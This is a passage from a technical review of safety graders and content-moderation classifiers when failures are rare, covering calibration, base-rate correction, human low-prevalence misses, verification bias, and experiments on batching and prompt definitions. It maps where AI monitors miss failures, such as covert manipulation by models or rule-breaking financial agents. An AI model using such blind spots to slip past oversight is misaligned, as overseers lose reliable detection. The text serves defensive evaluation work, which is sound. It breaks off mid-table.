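All of these calculations assume good calibration, which means that about 90% of the outputs scored 0.9 are failures, about 10% of those scored 0.1 are failures, and so on. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort a grader's verdicts into bins by its confidence in them, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps in proportion to the number of verdicts:

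ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of verdicts in a bin and N is the total. When failures are rare, easy, harmless outputs get nearly all the weight. Suppose a grader scores 500 of 100,000 conversations at 0.9 and only 50 of those 500 are failures. The gap in that bin is 80 percentage points, but it adds only 0.4 points to the ECE. If Grader C called every conversation safe with 99.9% confidence and was right 99.9% of the time, it would have a perfect ECE of zero, even though its recall would also be zero.

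The same thing happens in milder form with real models. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) tested language models as content moderators on seven safety benchmarks, each split about evenly between harmful and benign items. Of the five models in the main ranking, OLMo-2-7B had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE), 12.7 points, but it missed 54% of the harmful items. Llama-3.1-8B erred in the opposite direction, flagging 85% of benign items. Its ECE was 3 points on harmful items and 73 on benign ones.

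A breakdown by true class exposes such differences, but it measures missed failures as well as calibration. If one in ten outputs with a score of 10% fails, that score is exactly right, but it looks badly wrong for the output that failed. Developers can check calibration more directly by testing whether outputs with scores near the threshold fail as often as the scores imply.

*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) found overconfidence across a range of safety classifiers, and poor calibration when users wrote adversarial inputs. Calibration varies among newer classifiers. Lek and colleagues report an expected calibration error (ECE) of 8.8 points for LLaDA-Guard and 13.8 for Qwen3Guard, which has a more conventional design.

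Temperature scaling, a common fix, divides every log-odds score by the same number to make the scores less extreme. It reduced the ECE of Hu's general-purpose models by a factor of 2.8 to 6, but it changed no verdicts, because dividing log-odds by a positive number never moves a score across 50%. A developer must also lower the threshold to catch more failures.

Adjusting a grader's decision threshold works only if the grader gives a useful range of scores. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compared a safety classifier that returns only a label with one that reasons first. The label-only classifier had an expected calibration error of 4.3 points, which temperature scaling reduced to 1.5. The reasoning classifier put 99.8% of its scores at zero or one, so moving the threshold between them would change very few decisions. When false flags were limited to 1% of benign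 content, the reasoning classifier kept only about a tenth of its recall.

Asking a language model to state its confidence isn't a reliable solution. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 leading models using the Brier score, the average squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome. The most accurate model wasn't the best calibrated, and several models did worse than a baseline that guesses at random but states its confidence correctly. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), smaller models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, state nearly maximum confidence in over 90% of cases, whether they are right or wrong.

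Hu nevertheless found that stated confidence was better calibrated than the models' internal answer probabilities. The two findings are compatible, since a model that always states 80% confidence and is right 80% of the time has an ECE of zero, but its stated confidence doesn't help find its errors. The 1-to-10 scale on which Hu's models stated their confidence is also too coarse for a threshold of 0.1%.

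### Correcting scores for a new base rate

A developer who knows the base rate of the new material can correct each score with the odds formula. When the base rate is unknown, *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) gives a method for estimating it from the unlabelled scores. The method starts with the base rate in the training set as its estimate and corrects every score for it. The average of the corrected scores becomes the new estimate, and these steps repeat until the estimate settles.

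The team tested the method on a neural network trained with two equally common classes. When one class made up 10% of the new data, the method estimated its share at 14.7%, and accuracy rose from 90.1% to 93.6%. Knowing the true base rate would have given 94.0%. But 10% was the lowest base rate tested. If one output in 1,000 were a failure, an error of 4.7 percentage points would be 47 times the true rate.

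The correction can also increase misses. At a base rate of 0.1%, it lowers every score, and only an original score above 99.9% stays above 50%. Saerens and colleagues judged success by accuracy, which improves when a classifier flags less of a rare class. A developer who cares more about misses needs to correct the scores and then set the threshold according to how much worse a miss is than a false alarm.

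The method requires scores that are already fairly well calibrated. In *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026) applied it to Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities over a list of options, and simulated changes in class frequencies on five datasets. On hate-speech data, the method reduced Jev's expected calibration error from 27.1 to 25.4 points. Recalibrating the scores with labelled examples before applying the method reduced the error to 7.1. The method made a statistically significant difference on only two of the five datasets.

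Moderate changes in class frequencies mostly raised expected calibration error (ECE) by less than 1.5 points, so poor calibration before the change was the larger problem. That may not hold for safety graders, because their class frequencies can change much more. If a grader moves from an evenly split test set to traffic with one failure in 1,000, the odds of a failure fall by a factor of 999.

### Resampling and reweighting

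Developers often change the training data instead of correcting scores afterwards. They can discard examples of the common class, duplicate examples of the rare one, or create artificial rare examples by blending real ones. They can also leave the data unchanged and give errors on rare examples more weight in the loss.

van den Goorbergh and colleagues tested the three resampling methods in 24 simulated settings. All of them raised recall at a threshold of 50%, but moving the threshold on the original model did so about as well. None improved the model's ability to rank events above non-events, and discarding common examples often made it worse. Resampling also inflated the probabilities. When 1% of cases were events, it typically made the estimated odds at least 90 times too high. This is about what the odds formula predicts, since moving from 1% to an even split multiplies the base-rate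 odds by 99. Recalibrating on the original data removed the error.

This is good evidence against resampling for logistic regression when the original data are available. It is weaker evidence about neural networks and events rarer than 1%, neither of which the team tested. Other results are mixed. *Development of a Machine Learning-Based Predictive Model and Clinically Oriented Web Application*, a paper on deaths after heart surgery, describes earlier work in which a combination of oversampling methods improved the detection of rare deaths. It also cites studies in which resampling led models to predict too many events.

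Meher gave each hijacking 278 times the weight of a non-hijacking attack, but Confli-mBERT still caught only 40 of 154 hijackings. Reweighting makes the same 613 training examples count for more, but it doesn't add any new kinds of hijacking for the classifier to learn from.

Balanced training data is easier to justify when labels are expensive. King and Zeng recommend collecting all the available events and usually no more than two to five times as many non-events, then correcting the probabilities for the true base rate. Their data on international conflict contained 303,814 yearly observations of pairs of countries, of which 1,042 were at war. A researcher could keep every war and about 5,000 of the peaceful cases and lose little information. Similarly, a developer can reasonably train a safety classifier on a balanced set, as long as nobody reads its raw scores as probabilities in live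 traffic.

### What applies to prompted language models

The cost rule, the odds formula and the weakness of ECE apply to any grader that returns probabilities, however its developer built it. The account of how training produces misses applies less readily to a prompted model. Such a model hasn't learned the grading task from a set of labelled outputs, so class imbalance in such a set can't lower its scores, and King and Zeng's small-sample bias has no direct counterpart.

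It has no training base rate to correct from either. Iqbal and colleagues instead use an "implicit prior", the average probability a model gives across a sample of unlabelled material. On the hate-speech data, where 31% of the examples were hate speech, three models had implicit priors of 44% to 58%, so they leaned towards finding too much of it. Hu found opposite results for OLMo and Llama given the same instructions, which also suggests that the direction of error depends on the model.

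Prompted models may miss rare failures because similar examples were scarce in their general training, but this is only a conjecture. ConfliBERT's advantage on rare attack types makes it plausible, but a model can also miss a class for reasons unrelated to rarity. Meher gave six prompted models a list of the nine attack types and no examples. Gemini 3 Flash did about as well as the trained classifiers on bombings, with an F1 score of 0.95, but scored only 0.07 on attacks labelled "Unknown", the third most common type. The prompt didn't explain when the human coders used that label.

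It is also uncertain whether a prompted grader's recall depends on the base rate of the material it reads. If it reads each output separately under a fixed prompt, it has no information about how common failures are in the others, so rarity alone can't change its verdict on any one output. Its recall could still be lower in live traffic if the failures there are harder to recognise than those in the test set. A prompt that states the base rate or shows the grader many outputs at once could let the base rate itself affect its verdicts.

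## What medical and security screening shows about rare targets

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect and have studied it mainly in tasks modelled on baggage checks and cancer screening. It matters for automated grading because developers check graders against labels from human reviewers, who are looking for rare failures. Medical researchers have also explained why a test's measured accuracy can differ from its accuracy in use, and the same reasons apply to graders.

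### How many rare targets people miss

In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and co-authors asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images designed to have some of the ambiguity and overlapping shapes of X-rays (Wolfe, 2016, *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*). When the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, the share of targets that volunteers missed rose from 7% to 30% (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025, *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*). False positives, which psychologists call false alarms, became less common.

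People may miss even rarer targets more often. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes results from Airport Scanner, a game in which players look for 78 kinds of illegal item. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The comparison is between different items, so players may have missed some of the rare ones because they were harder to recognise.

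The best evidence from real work comes from *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013). Over nine months, the researchers added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of 14 hospital radiologists. This raised the share of cancers from about 0.3% to only 1%, and no radiologist reported noticing anything unusual about an inserted case. Nine months after this phase ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a laboratory, so half the cases they saw there had cancer.

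The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the laboratory. Their false-positive rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, a difference that could be due to chance. All six laboratory readers found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one reader found each of the other eight. The images therefore contained enough information for an expert to find all 15.

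In the laboratory, the radiologists knew they were in a study, so the two settings differed in more than how common cancer was. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation is unlikely to explain the result, because radiologists should try harder when they think a real patient is involved. They could not run a cleaner experiment because radiologists would notice if half their patients suddenly had cancer, and a laboratory test with cancer in 1% of cases would require thousands of normal mammograms. The clinic miss rate also comes from a single reading of each of 50 cancers, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 44%.

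Wolfe suggests that low prevalence might cause half of all misses in breast screening. That estimate is based on the assumption that prevalence explains the whole difference in miss rates between the clinic and the laboratory, which the study's design can't establish.

### A stricter criterion and an earlier stop

Signal detection theory treats an observer's ability to tell targets from non-targets as separate from the observer's willingness to say "present". In this model, each image gives some amount of evidence for a target. Images with a target usually give more evidence than those without, but the two groups overlap. The observer says "present" whenever the evidence exceeds a cutoff, called the criterion. The distance between the two groups' average evidence, in standard deviations, is called d′ (pronounced "d-prime"). Psychologists also call d′ "sensitivity", which in medicine means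 recall.

If the evidence in each group follows a bell curve of the same width, then

d′ = z(recall) − z(false-positive rate)

c = −½ × [z(recall) + z(false-positive rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, and a higher c means a stricter criterion. Applying the formulas to the radiologists' average error rates gives:

| | Clinic, about 1% cancers | Laboratory, 50% cancers |
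|---|---:|---:|
| Recall | 70% | 88% |
| False-positive rate | 20% | 27% |
| d′ | 1.37 | 1.79 |
| c | 0.16 | −0.28 |

In the clinic, the radiologists had both a stricter criterion and a lower d′. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, also conclude from these data that low prevalence seems to reduce d′ for mammograms. Most other studies have found a change only in the criterion.

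A stricter criterion can be reasonable when targets are rare. The same evidence is then less likely to indicate a target, so someone who wants to be right as often as possible should demand more of it. If the error rates above applied to 100,000 women, 300 of them with cancer, readers who performed as they did in the laboratory would find 54 more cancers than readers who performed as they did in the clinic, but they would also raise about 7,000 more false alarms, or roughly 130 for each additional cancer. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a miss does compared with a false alarm, as it does when a developer sets a classifier's threshold.

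The other proposed cause of misses is that people stop looking too soon. In a model that Wolfe and Van Wert published in 2010, observers have a quitting threshold as well as a criterion, and both change when targets become rare. After many images without a target, people spend less time on each one before answering "absent". With a lower quitting threshold, observers can miss a target that they would have recognised immediately if they had looked at it.

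Eye tracking helps to show why people miss rare targets. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had volunteers look for rare letters among similar ones. In the ordinary condition, the volunteers missed 32% of the targets. They never looked directly at more than half of the targets they missed. In the remaining misses, they looked at the target and still answered "absent".

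### What feedback does to the criterion

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared searches with targets on 40% to 60% of trials to searches with targets on 1% to 30%. When targets were rare, searchers' criterion for reporting one was 1.8 standard deviations stricter, a very large effect, but their ability to distinguish targets from non-targets (d′) did not change reliably. Professional searchers did not differ reliably from novices.

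The shift was larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. This feedback added about one standard deviation to the shift, although the uncertainty interval ran from 0.1 to 1.9. Caruso and colleagues argue that when targets are rare, nearly all the feedback confirms that "absent" was correct, so people learn to expect that answer. Feedback given only after a block of trials had no detectable effect, but all the evidence on this came from one publication.

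Without feedback, the tendency to miss rare targets can disappear or even reverse. In *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026), volunteers searched for a letter T that appeared on either 80% or 20% of trials. Those who received feedback missed more targets in the 20% condition, while those who received none showed no reliable change in misses but raised more false alarms. Cox suggests that people without feedback may believe they are missing targets and become readier to report one. Psychologists had already found a similar pattern when people sort items one at a time. As examples of a category become rarer, people widen the category, which psychologists call prevalence-induced concept change.

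Caruso and colleagues infer that laboratory studies with constant feedback may exaggerate the low-prevalence effect for jobs in which people rarely learn whether they were right. The mammogram study is evidence against this, because radiologists missed far more cancers in the clinic even though they seldom find out immediately whether they were right. Radiologists may expect few cancers even without feedback, because they know from training and experience that cancers are rare.

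The meta-analysis is better evidence for the direction of the criterion shift than for its size. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which may be because studies with weak results went unpublished or because the studies differed in design. Fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data. Most low-prevalence conditions had target rates between 2% and 5%, and few were below 1%, so the results are weak evidence about targets as rare as one in 10,000.

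### Remedies and the false alarms they add

Many attempts to reduce these misses have failed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (Peltier and Becker, 2017) lists forced delays and showing each image in two halves among the failures. Letting people correct a hasty answer removed the effect in one study, but later studies did not reproduce this. Double reading, in which two people search the same image, has had mixed results. If two readers each missed 30% of targets independently, they would both miss only 9%, but Chen and Howe cite evidence that the two readers tend to miss the same targets.

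Bursts of common targets have worked better. In 2007, Wolfe and co-authors gave volunteers 1,000 simulated baggage images, 2% of which contained a target, and no feedback. They interspersed ten blocks of 40 images, half of which contained targets, and told volunteers whether each answer in those blocks was right. Misses on the rare targets fell to the level seen at 50% prevalence. False alarms also rose and d′ (how well volunteers distinguished targets from non-targets) stayed about the same, so the bursts had mostly relaxed the criterion for reporting a target. Later studies with cytologists (who examine cells for disease) and airport screeners found an increase in d′ as well. Chen and Howe note that the benefit of a burst wears off within a few dozen trials.

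Becker and colleagues instead spread the extra targets through the task. In their later experiments, volunteers looked for a T or an O, each of which appeared on 10% of the 150 ordinary trials. They added 50 "probe" trials that always contained a target. Detection of the ordinary targets rose from 68.0% to 75.6% in one experiment and from 68.7% to 74.4% in another, and false alarms did not change significantly. Probes helped even without feedback, which suggests that they worked mainly by making targets seem more common.

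But when all the probes showed one letter, volunteers became no better at finding the other. Eye tracking showed that this was because the probes drew people's eyes towards shapes resembling the letter they saw most often. Airport security already projects fictitious weapons into images of real bags to train and test screeners. These results suggest that this practice may not help screeners notice a threat unlike any in the image library.

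Chen and Howe tested whether such extra targets could replace double reading. In the double-reading condition, two volunteers examined each image, and a third settled any disagreement. In the other condition, one volunteer examined each image at first, and the time saved was spent on "catch trials", which always contained a target. The catch trials raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. Volunteers in this condition found more of the real targets. But when the targets were blurred discs that resembled simulated tumours, false alarms nearly tripled, to about 20%, and d′ did not improve. Chen and Howe decided not to recommend a clinical trial.

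The two teams' results are consistent if the difficulty of the task determines how many extra false alarms come with catching more targets. A T looks different from an L to anyone who looks directly at it, so searching more effectively adds few false alarms. A blurred disc can look like the background even under close inspection, so a person can catch more of them only by accepting weaker evidence, which leads to more false alarms. Many safety failures, such as veiled threats, are probably more like the blurred discs.

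Misleading people about their performance also changes the criterion. Kunar and colleagues told some volunteers that they were missing about 40% of the cancers in a set of mammograms, while most people missed 20%. These volunteers missed fewer cancers and raised more false alarms, with no significant change in d′. When another group also received false feedback about their false alarms, misses did not fall and false alarms still rose. Stressing the medical importance of the task reduced misses without any false feedback.

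Payments can also reduce the low-prevalence effect. Kunar and colleagues describe an experiment by Navalpakkam and co-authors in which rewards for correct answers and penalties for misses reduced it. Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent (2023), in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, reduced it by attaching higher rewards to rarer targets. Penalising misses more heavily than false alarms gives people a reason to report a target on weaker evidence, so an organisation that tries this should expect more false alarms unless it penalises those as well.

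Selecting people who are good at finding rare targets may be easier than changing how people search. Peltier and Becker describe an earlier study of 40 volunteers in which three found none of the rare targets and eight found all of them. In their own study of 141 people, performance when targets were common correlated at 0.67 with performance when they were rare. An employer could therefore learn a good deal about how well a candidate would find rare targets from a short test with many targets, which would take much less time than a test with few.

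### Why measured accuracy may not hold in use

In medicine, a test's recall and false-positive rate often change with the base rate, although calculations of a grader's precision at a new base rate usually assume that they stay the same. *Variation of a test's sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence* (Leeflang et al., 2013) examined 23 meta-analyses of diagnostic tests. False-positive rates tended to be higher where the disease was more common, while recall showed no consistent trend. Prevalence itself may not cause these differences. For example, a larger share of patients at a specialist hospital than at a general practice have the disease, and the hospital's other patients are also more likely to have conditions that resemble it.

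If graders followed the same pattern, they would flag a smaller share of harmless outputs in ordinary traffic than on a benchmark full of failures. But the pattern is an average across medical tests and may not hold for a particular grader.

A test also looks better when researchers evaluate it on clear-cut cases. Doctors call this the spectrum effect. A blood test may easily distinguish people with advanced disease from healthy volunteers, yet perform poorly on patients with early symptoms. Suppose a grader catches 95% of blatant threats and 40% of veiled ones. On a test set in which 80% of the threats are blatant, its recall is 84%. In traffic where only 20% are blatant, the same grader's recall is 51%. Unusually difficult test cases make a test look worse. Evans and colleagues' radiologists were looking for fairly subtle cancers, so their 30% miss rate may not apply to cancers in general.

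Verification bias arises when researchers are more likely to check positive results than negative ones. A patient with a suspicious mammogram may have a biopsy, but a patient whose cancer the radiologist missed goes home without one, and the researchers may never learn of the error. Begg and Greenes described the problem and a correction for it in a 1983 paper on diagnostic tests.

Grader B, which catches 20 of the 100 failures in 100,000 conversations, shows how large the bias can be. Suppose reviewers read all 30 of its flags and a random sample of 5,000 unflagged conversations, and label every one correctly. On average, they will get these results:

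| | Flagged, all read | Unflagged, read | Unflagged, not read |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Failures | 20 | 4 | 76 |
| Non-failures | 10 | 4,996 | 94,894 |

If reviewers had read only the flags, they would have found 20 failures, all of them flagged, and measured recall would be 100%. Adding the 5,000 unflagged conversations lowers it to 20 out of 24, or 83%, but true recall is 20%. The measured false-positive rate is 10 out of 5,006, or 0.2%, which is about 20 times too high. Of these measures, only precision is correct, because it depends only on the flags.

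The correction divides the count in each group by the share of that group that reviewers read. They read about one in 20 unflagged conversations, so the four missed failures they found represent about 80, and estimated recall falls to 20%. The estimate is still uncertain because the sample could by chance have included two missed failures, which would have given an estimate of 33%, or six, which would have given 14%. The correction also assumes that reviewers were equally likely to read unflagged conversations with and without failures. It would fail if they had opened the conversations that users complained about.

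### What carries over to reviewers and graders

Reviewers who supply reference labels face the conditions that produce the low-prevalence effect. Two in three of the conversations Grader B flags are failures, but fewer than one in 1,000 of those it doesn't flag are. If, as failures become rarer, reviewers require more evidence to label one or read less carefully, they will overlook failures that the grader also missed.

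Reviewers may not err in the direction this suggests. Most of the evidence comes from searching images, which differs in many ways from labelling text. Reviewers may also receive little feedback, and in Cox's experiment people without feedback raised more false alarms rather than missing more targets. Either error can distort a grader's measured recall. If reviewers missed 12% of the failures among B's flags and 30% of those in the unflagged sample, B's estimated recall after correction would be about 24% instead of 20%. If they also mislabelled 0.1% of the harmless conversations in the sample as failures, they would add about five false failures. The correction would scale these up to about 100, and estimated recall would fall to about 10%.

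Developers can measure these errors by mixing conversations with known labels into the reviewers' work. Evans and colleagues used a similar method with mammograms and suggest that hospitals could use it routinely to audit their readers. Developers could measure misses with a few planted failures, which wouldn't change the base rate much, and false alarms with known harmless conversations. Making reviewers more alert would take far more planted failures. Becker and colleagues' probes raised the share of trials with a target from 20% to 40%. To reach 40% in traffic with one failure in 1,000, a developer would have to add about two planted failures for every three real conversations.

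People become stricter about what they count as a target when targets are rare, because they remember earlier cases or already expect few targets. A model grader that reads each conversation separately has no memory of earlier ones, so the human results don't show whether it will miss more failures when they are rare, and that has to be tested.

A trained grader could, however, learn a strict criterion for flagging failures from its training labels. If reviewers overlooked borderline failures while labelling mostly harmless material, the grader would learn to call similar failures safe. It would miss them at any base rate, and if the same reviewers labelled the validation sample, many of those misses would count as correct verdicts.

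## Experiments that change how rare a failure is or what the grader is told

A failure can be rare across cases, as when one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, or sparse within a case, as when one step of a 200-step agent run is harmful. Rarity across cases can affect a grader's verdicts only if its prompt contains other cases, earlier verdicts or a stated base rate. Sparseness within a case can affect any grader, because the grader also reads the harmless material.

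### Harmful sentences in a long input

In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025) varied how rare harmful sentences were. They shuffled harmful and harmless sentences from three datasets (hate speech, offensive language and toxic comments) into numbered lists and asked models for the numbers of the harmful ones. The lists were 600 to 6,000 tokens (words or parts of words) long, and harmful sentences made up 5%, 10%, 25% or 50% of each. They ran 128 trials per setting on versions of Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

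Recall rose as harmful sentences made up a larger share of the list and fell as the lists became longer. When the same models were given one sentence at a time, they instead flagged too many. Llama 3 caught 98% of the toxic comments, but it flagged 37% of all comments when only 11% were toxic, so 28% of its flags were correct.

Recall may rise with density partly because the models flag sentences more readily. In the lists, the share of sentences the models flagged roughly matched the share that were harmful. A model that flagged the right number of sentences but chose them at random would have a recall of 5% at a density of 5%, and 50% at a density of 50%. Ghorbanpour and Fraser also found that the models became worse at recognising harmless sentences at the highest density, as would be expected if they were flagging more readily.

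The effect of length is better evidence that harmful sentences become harder to pick out. If a model flags the same share of a longer list but finds a smaller share of the harmful sentences, a larger share of its flags must be wrong. In another experiment, the team kept the number of harmful sentences fixed and added harmless ones, and both recall and precision fell. The smaller share of harmful sentences would by itself have lowered precision, but not recall. The models generally found harmful sentences most reliably near the beginning of a list and least reliably near the end.

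These results may not apply fully to safety graders. The models were small, and the shuffled sentences were unconnected, unlike the turns of a conversation or the steps of an agent run. The list prompt also told the models to output nothing if unsure, which encourages misses. The single-sentence prompt had a similar rule, so the rule can't easily explain the whole difference, but a model reading a list might have applied it to the entire list rather than to each sentence.

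The task also differed from most safety grading, in which one verdict covers the whole case. The sentences averaged about 30 tokens, so a 6,000-token list in which 5% of the sentences were harmful still had about ten harmful sentences. A grader giving one verdict on that list could miss most of them and still flag it, but if an agent run has only one harmful step, the grader has to catch that step to flag the run.

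A developer could split long cases into short pieces and grade each one, but this makes false flags more likely. If a grader wrongly flags 1% of harmless pieces and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one piece in about 39% of harmless cases split into 50 pieces. Splitting can also hide a failure that consists of several steps, each harmless by itself.

### Several cases in one prompt or conversation

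Developers who want to save money can put many cases in one prompt and ask for a verdict on each. In *Judged in Company*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) tested this on 2,000 social media comments, using five models with 4 to 9 billion parameters. Moving the comments to different random batches of 25 changed 13% to 16% of the verdicts on whether they were harmful. Trivial edits, such as renaming the comments' labels or rewording the instruction, changed at most 6.5%.

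The usual measures would hardly have shown the problem. Grading comments in batches instead of alone changed AUROC by no more than 0.033, and slightly improved it for Gemma-4. Yet Gemma-4 flagged 49% of the comments when it read them alone and 31% in batches. Granite's share fell from 59% to 43%, while GLM-4's stayed at 48%. Three of four larger models, with 14 to 32 billion parameters, also flagged considerably fewer comments in batches.

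To find out why, the team edited the prompt and the partly written answer just before the verdict on one item. Replacing either the neighbouring texts or the model's verdicts on them changed many decisions. The experiment doesn't show what happens when failures become rarer, because the batches were random samples from the same comments.

Hida, Ribeiro and Hida (2026), in *Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews*, come closer to testing rarity, though not on a safety task. They asked Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5 mini to decide which studies belonged in each of five literature reviews. The share of relevant studies ranged from 2.9% to 53%. The table shows how the share that each model included changed when it read studies in batches of 20 instead of one at a time:

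| Relevant studies | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-5 mini |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2.9% | +7.8 points | −0.7 points |
| 3.5% | +4.3 points | +0.6 points |
| 10.5% | +3.5 points | −0.3 points |
| 17.4% | +10.5 points | +6.0 points |
| 53.0% | −25.3 points | −11.0 points |

People usually become less willing to report a target when targets are rare. Llama instead included more studies in the four reviews with few relevant ones, and far fewer in the balanced review. Hida and colleagues suggest that Llama may have moved towards an intermediate share of inclusions in every batch. This explanation is tentative because the reviews also differed in topic and criteria, and only one was close to balanced.

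Including more studies didn't always improve decisions. In the review with 3.5% relevant studies, batching led Llama to include 101 studies that it had excluded when reading them one at a time, and only 29 of them were relevant.

A grader also sees its earlier verdicts if a developer sends it one case after another in the same conversation. Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, tested this arrangement with 12 models on content moderation, code review and judgements about whether meals were healthy. Before each test item, the conversation contained 5 to 50 earlier questions and answers. The answers were 90% "yes", 90% "no" or evenly split. The moderation question was "Is this comment appropriate?", so a history of mostly "yes" resembles traffic in which failures are rare.

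That history made a "yes" about five percentage points more likely than no history did, averaged over the three subjects. The effect was largest on items where a model was already unsure, and five earlier answers had about as much effect as 50. For moderation, the overall effect was barely distinguishable from zero.

It is less clear that the rarity of "no" caused the shift, since any history might have had some effect. A balanced history should settle this, but Temkit's account of that condition is inconsistent. The text describes a shift of about ten points towards "no", but under the scoring formula, the same figure is a shift towards "yes". If the text is right, a mostly harmless history makes a grader less likely to flag than a balanced one does, and if the formula is right, more likely.

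Temkit recommends grading each case in a fresh prompt, as do Xie and Alanwar. This costs more, but a developer can recover much of the difference by caching the shared instructions so that the model doesn't process them again for every case. Grading cases separately removes the influence of their neighbours, but it doesn't guarantee better verdicts. Where single and batched verdicts differed in Xie and Alanwar's experiments, the batched ones sometimes matched the human labels better.

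### Stating the base rate

A developer can also tell the grader how common failures are. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked models with 4 to 12 billion parameters whether German texts were written by a person or an AI, and stated in the prompt that either 20% or 80% were AI-written. The odds of AI authorship are 1 to 4 at 20% and 4 to 1 at 80%, so a judge who took the statement at face value would give every text odds 16 times as high under the 80% prompt as under the 20% prompt.

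The six base models, which had no training as assistants, underreacted, typically multiplying the odds by 1.2 to 4. After assistant training, five of the six overreacted, multiplying the odds by 39 or more. Part of this difference came from the trained models giving more extreme odds in general. The size of the shift also depended on whether the prompt named the AI share or the human share first. The statement mainly moved the criterion. It changed d′, which measures the ability to tell the two kinds of text apart, by only 0.14 on average and in no consistent direction.

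Hida and colleagues found much smaller effects when they told their models the true share of relevant studies. When the models read studies one at a time, this information changed 0.9% to 2.3% of Llama's decisions, depending on the review, and 0.5% to 6.3% of GPT-5 mini's. When Llama read studies in batches, the information changed none of its 6,642 decisions.

The two results may be compatible. Laubrock compared two very different stated shares and measured changes in the odds, which can be large without changing the verdict. Many of the models were also close to guessing, so they had little other evidence to offset the stated share. Hida and colleagues compared a true statement with no statement and counted changed decisions.

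Neither experiment involved safety failures or a share below 2.9%. A grader that applied a very low stated base rate literally would flag almost nothing at a threshold of 50%, just as a classifier does after its scores are corrected for a low base rate. A developer who states a low base rate should therefore also lower the threshold or ask the grader to weigh the harm of missing a failure.

### Naming the kind of failure

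The definition in the grader's prompt can matter more than the base rate. *Unknown Unknowns* (Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr, 2026) tested graders on ten kinds of covert influence, including undisclosed product promotion, emotional manipulation and invented claims of public agreement. The researchers wrote 400 prompts for each kind and set up two small models to produce the behaviour in half of the replies, so they knew the correct labels in advance. People checked a tenth of the data.

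Each grader read the user's request and the reply. In one condition, the prompt described the exact kind of influence to look for. In another, it gave all ten definitions. In the third, it asked about manipulation in general and gave none of the definitions. The table shows average error rates and J, which is recall minus the false-positive rate. The team did not test Claude Opus 4 with all ten definitions.

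| Grader | Definitions given | Miss rate | False-positive rate | J |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4.1 | Exact kind | 12% | 10% | 0.78 |
| | All ten | 9% | 29% | 0.62 |
| | None | 20% | 19% | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.4 | Exact kind | 18% | 11% | 0.71 |
| | All ten | 18% | 21% | 0.61 |
| | None | 27% | 10% | 0.63 |
| o3 | Exact kind | 22% | 10% | 0.68 |
| | All ten | 33% | 13% | 0.54 |
| | None | 52% | 3% | 0.45 |
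| Claude Opus 4 | Exact kind | 7% | 15% | 0.78 |
| | None | 2% | 66% | 0.32 |

Every grader separated manipulative from harmless replies best when it had the exact definition. Without the definitions, o3 missed more than half of the manipulative replies and rarely flagged harmless ones, whereas Claude Opus 4 caught nearly all the manipulative replies but also flagged two-thirds of the harmless ones. A vague instruction can therefore produce too few flags or too many, depending on the model.

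Giving the graders all ten definitions was a poor substitute for naming the right one. It helped o3, but J for the two GPT models was about the same as with no definitions, because they missed fewer failures but raised more false flags. Some of these flags may have been correct, since each reply was labelled for only one kind of influence and might have contained another. Incomplete labels can't explain the misses, because the behaviour the graders overlooked was deliberately obvious.

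*Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes a similar effect in audits of financial agents. When the prompt named the rule the agent had broken, recall rose from 30% to 83% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and from 32% to 93% for GLM-5. The paper doesn't give precision for this comparison, so part of the gain may have come from the models flagging more readily. Taking the majority verdict of three attempts helped much less, raising recall to 50% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and making no reliable difference for GLM-5.

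A developer who knows the ten kinds of influence could run ten graders, each with one definition. But if each grader wrongly flagged 10% of harmless replies, and the errors were independent, about 65% of harmless replies would be flagged at least once. Adding narrow graders is therefore useful only when each has a very low false-positive rate.

Someone also has to think of a category before they can name it. A developer is less likely to have a definition for a failure that hardly ever happens, just as the rubrics in live products may have no category that fits one. Rarity could therefore lower recall even when the grader reads each case separately. This is plausible, but Srivastav and colleagues didn't test it, because they chose which definitions to withhold and made every kind of influence equally common.

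### Calculations that hold the error rates fixed

Srivastav and colleagues also calculated how precise the graders would be if covert influence were rarer than in their evenly split test set. They applied Bayes' rule at base rates of 10%, 1% and 0.1%. For graders without definitions, the average error rates give these results:

| Base rate | o3 precision | o3 miss rate | Claude Opus 4 precision | Claude Opus 4 miss rate |
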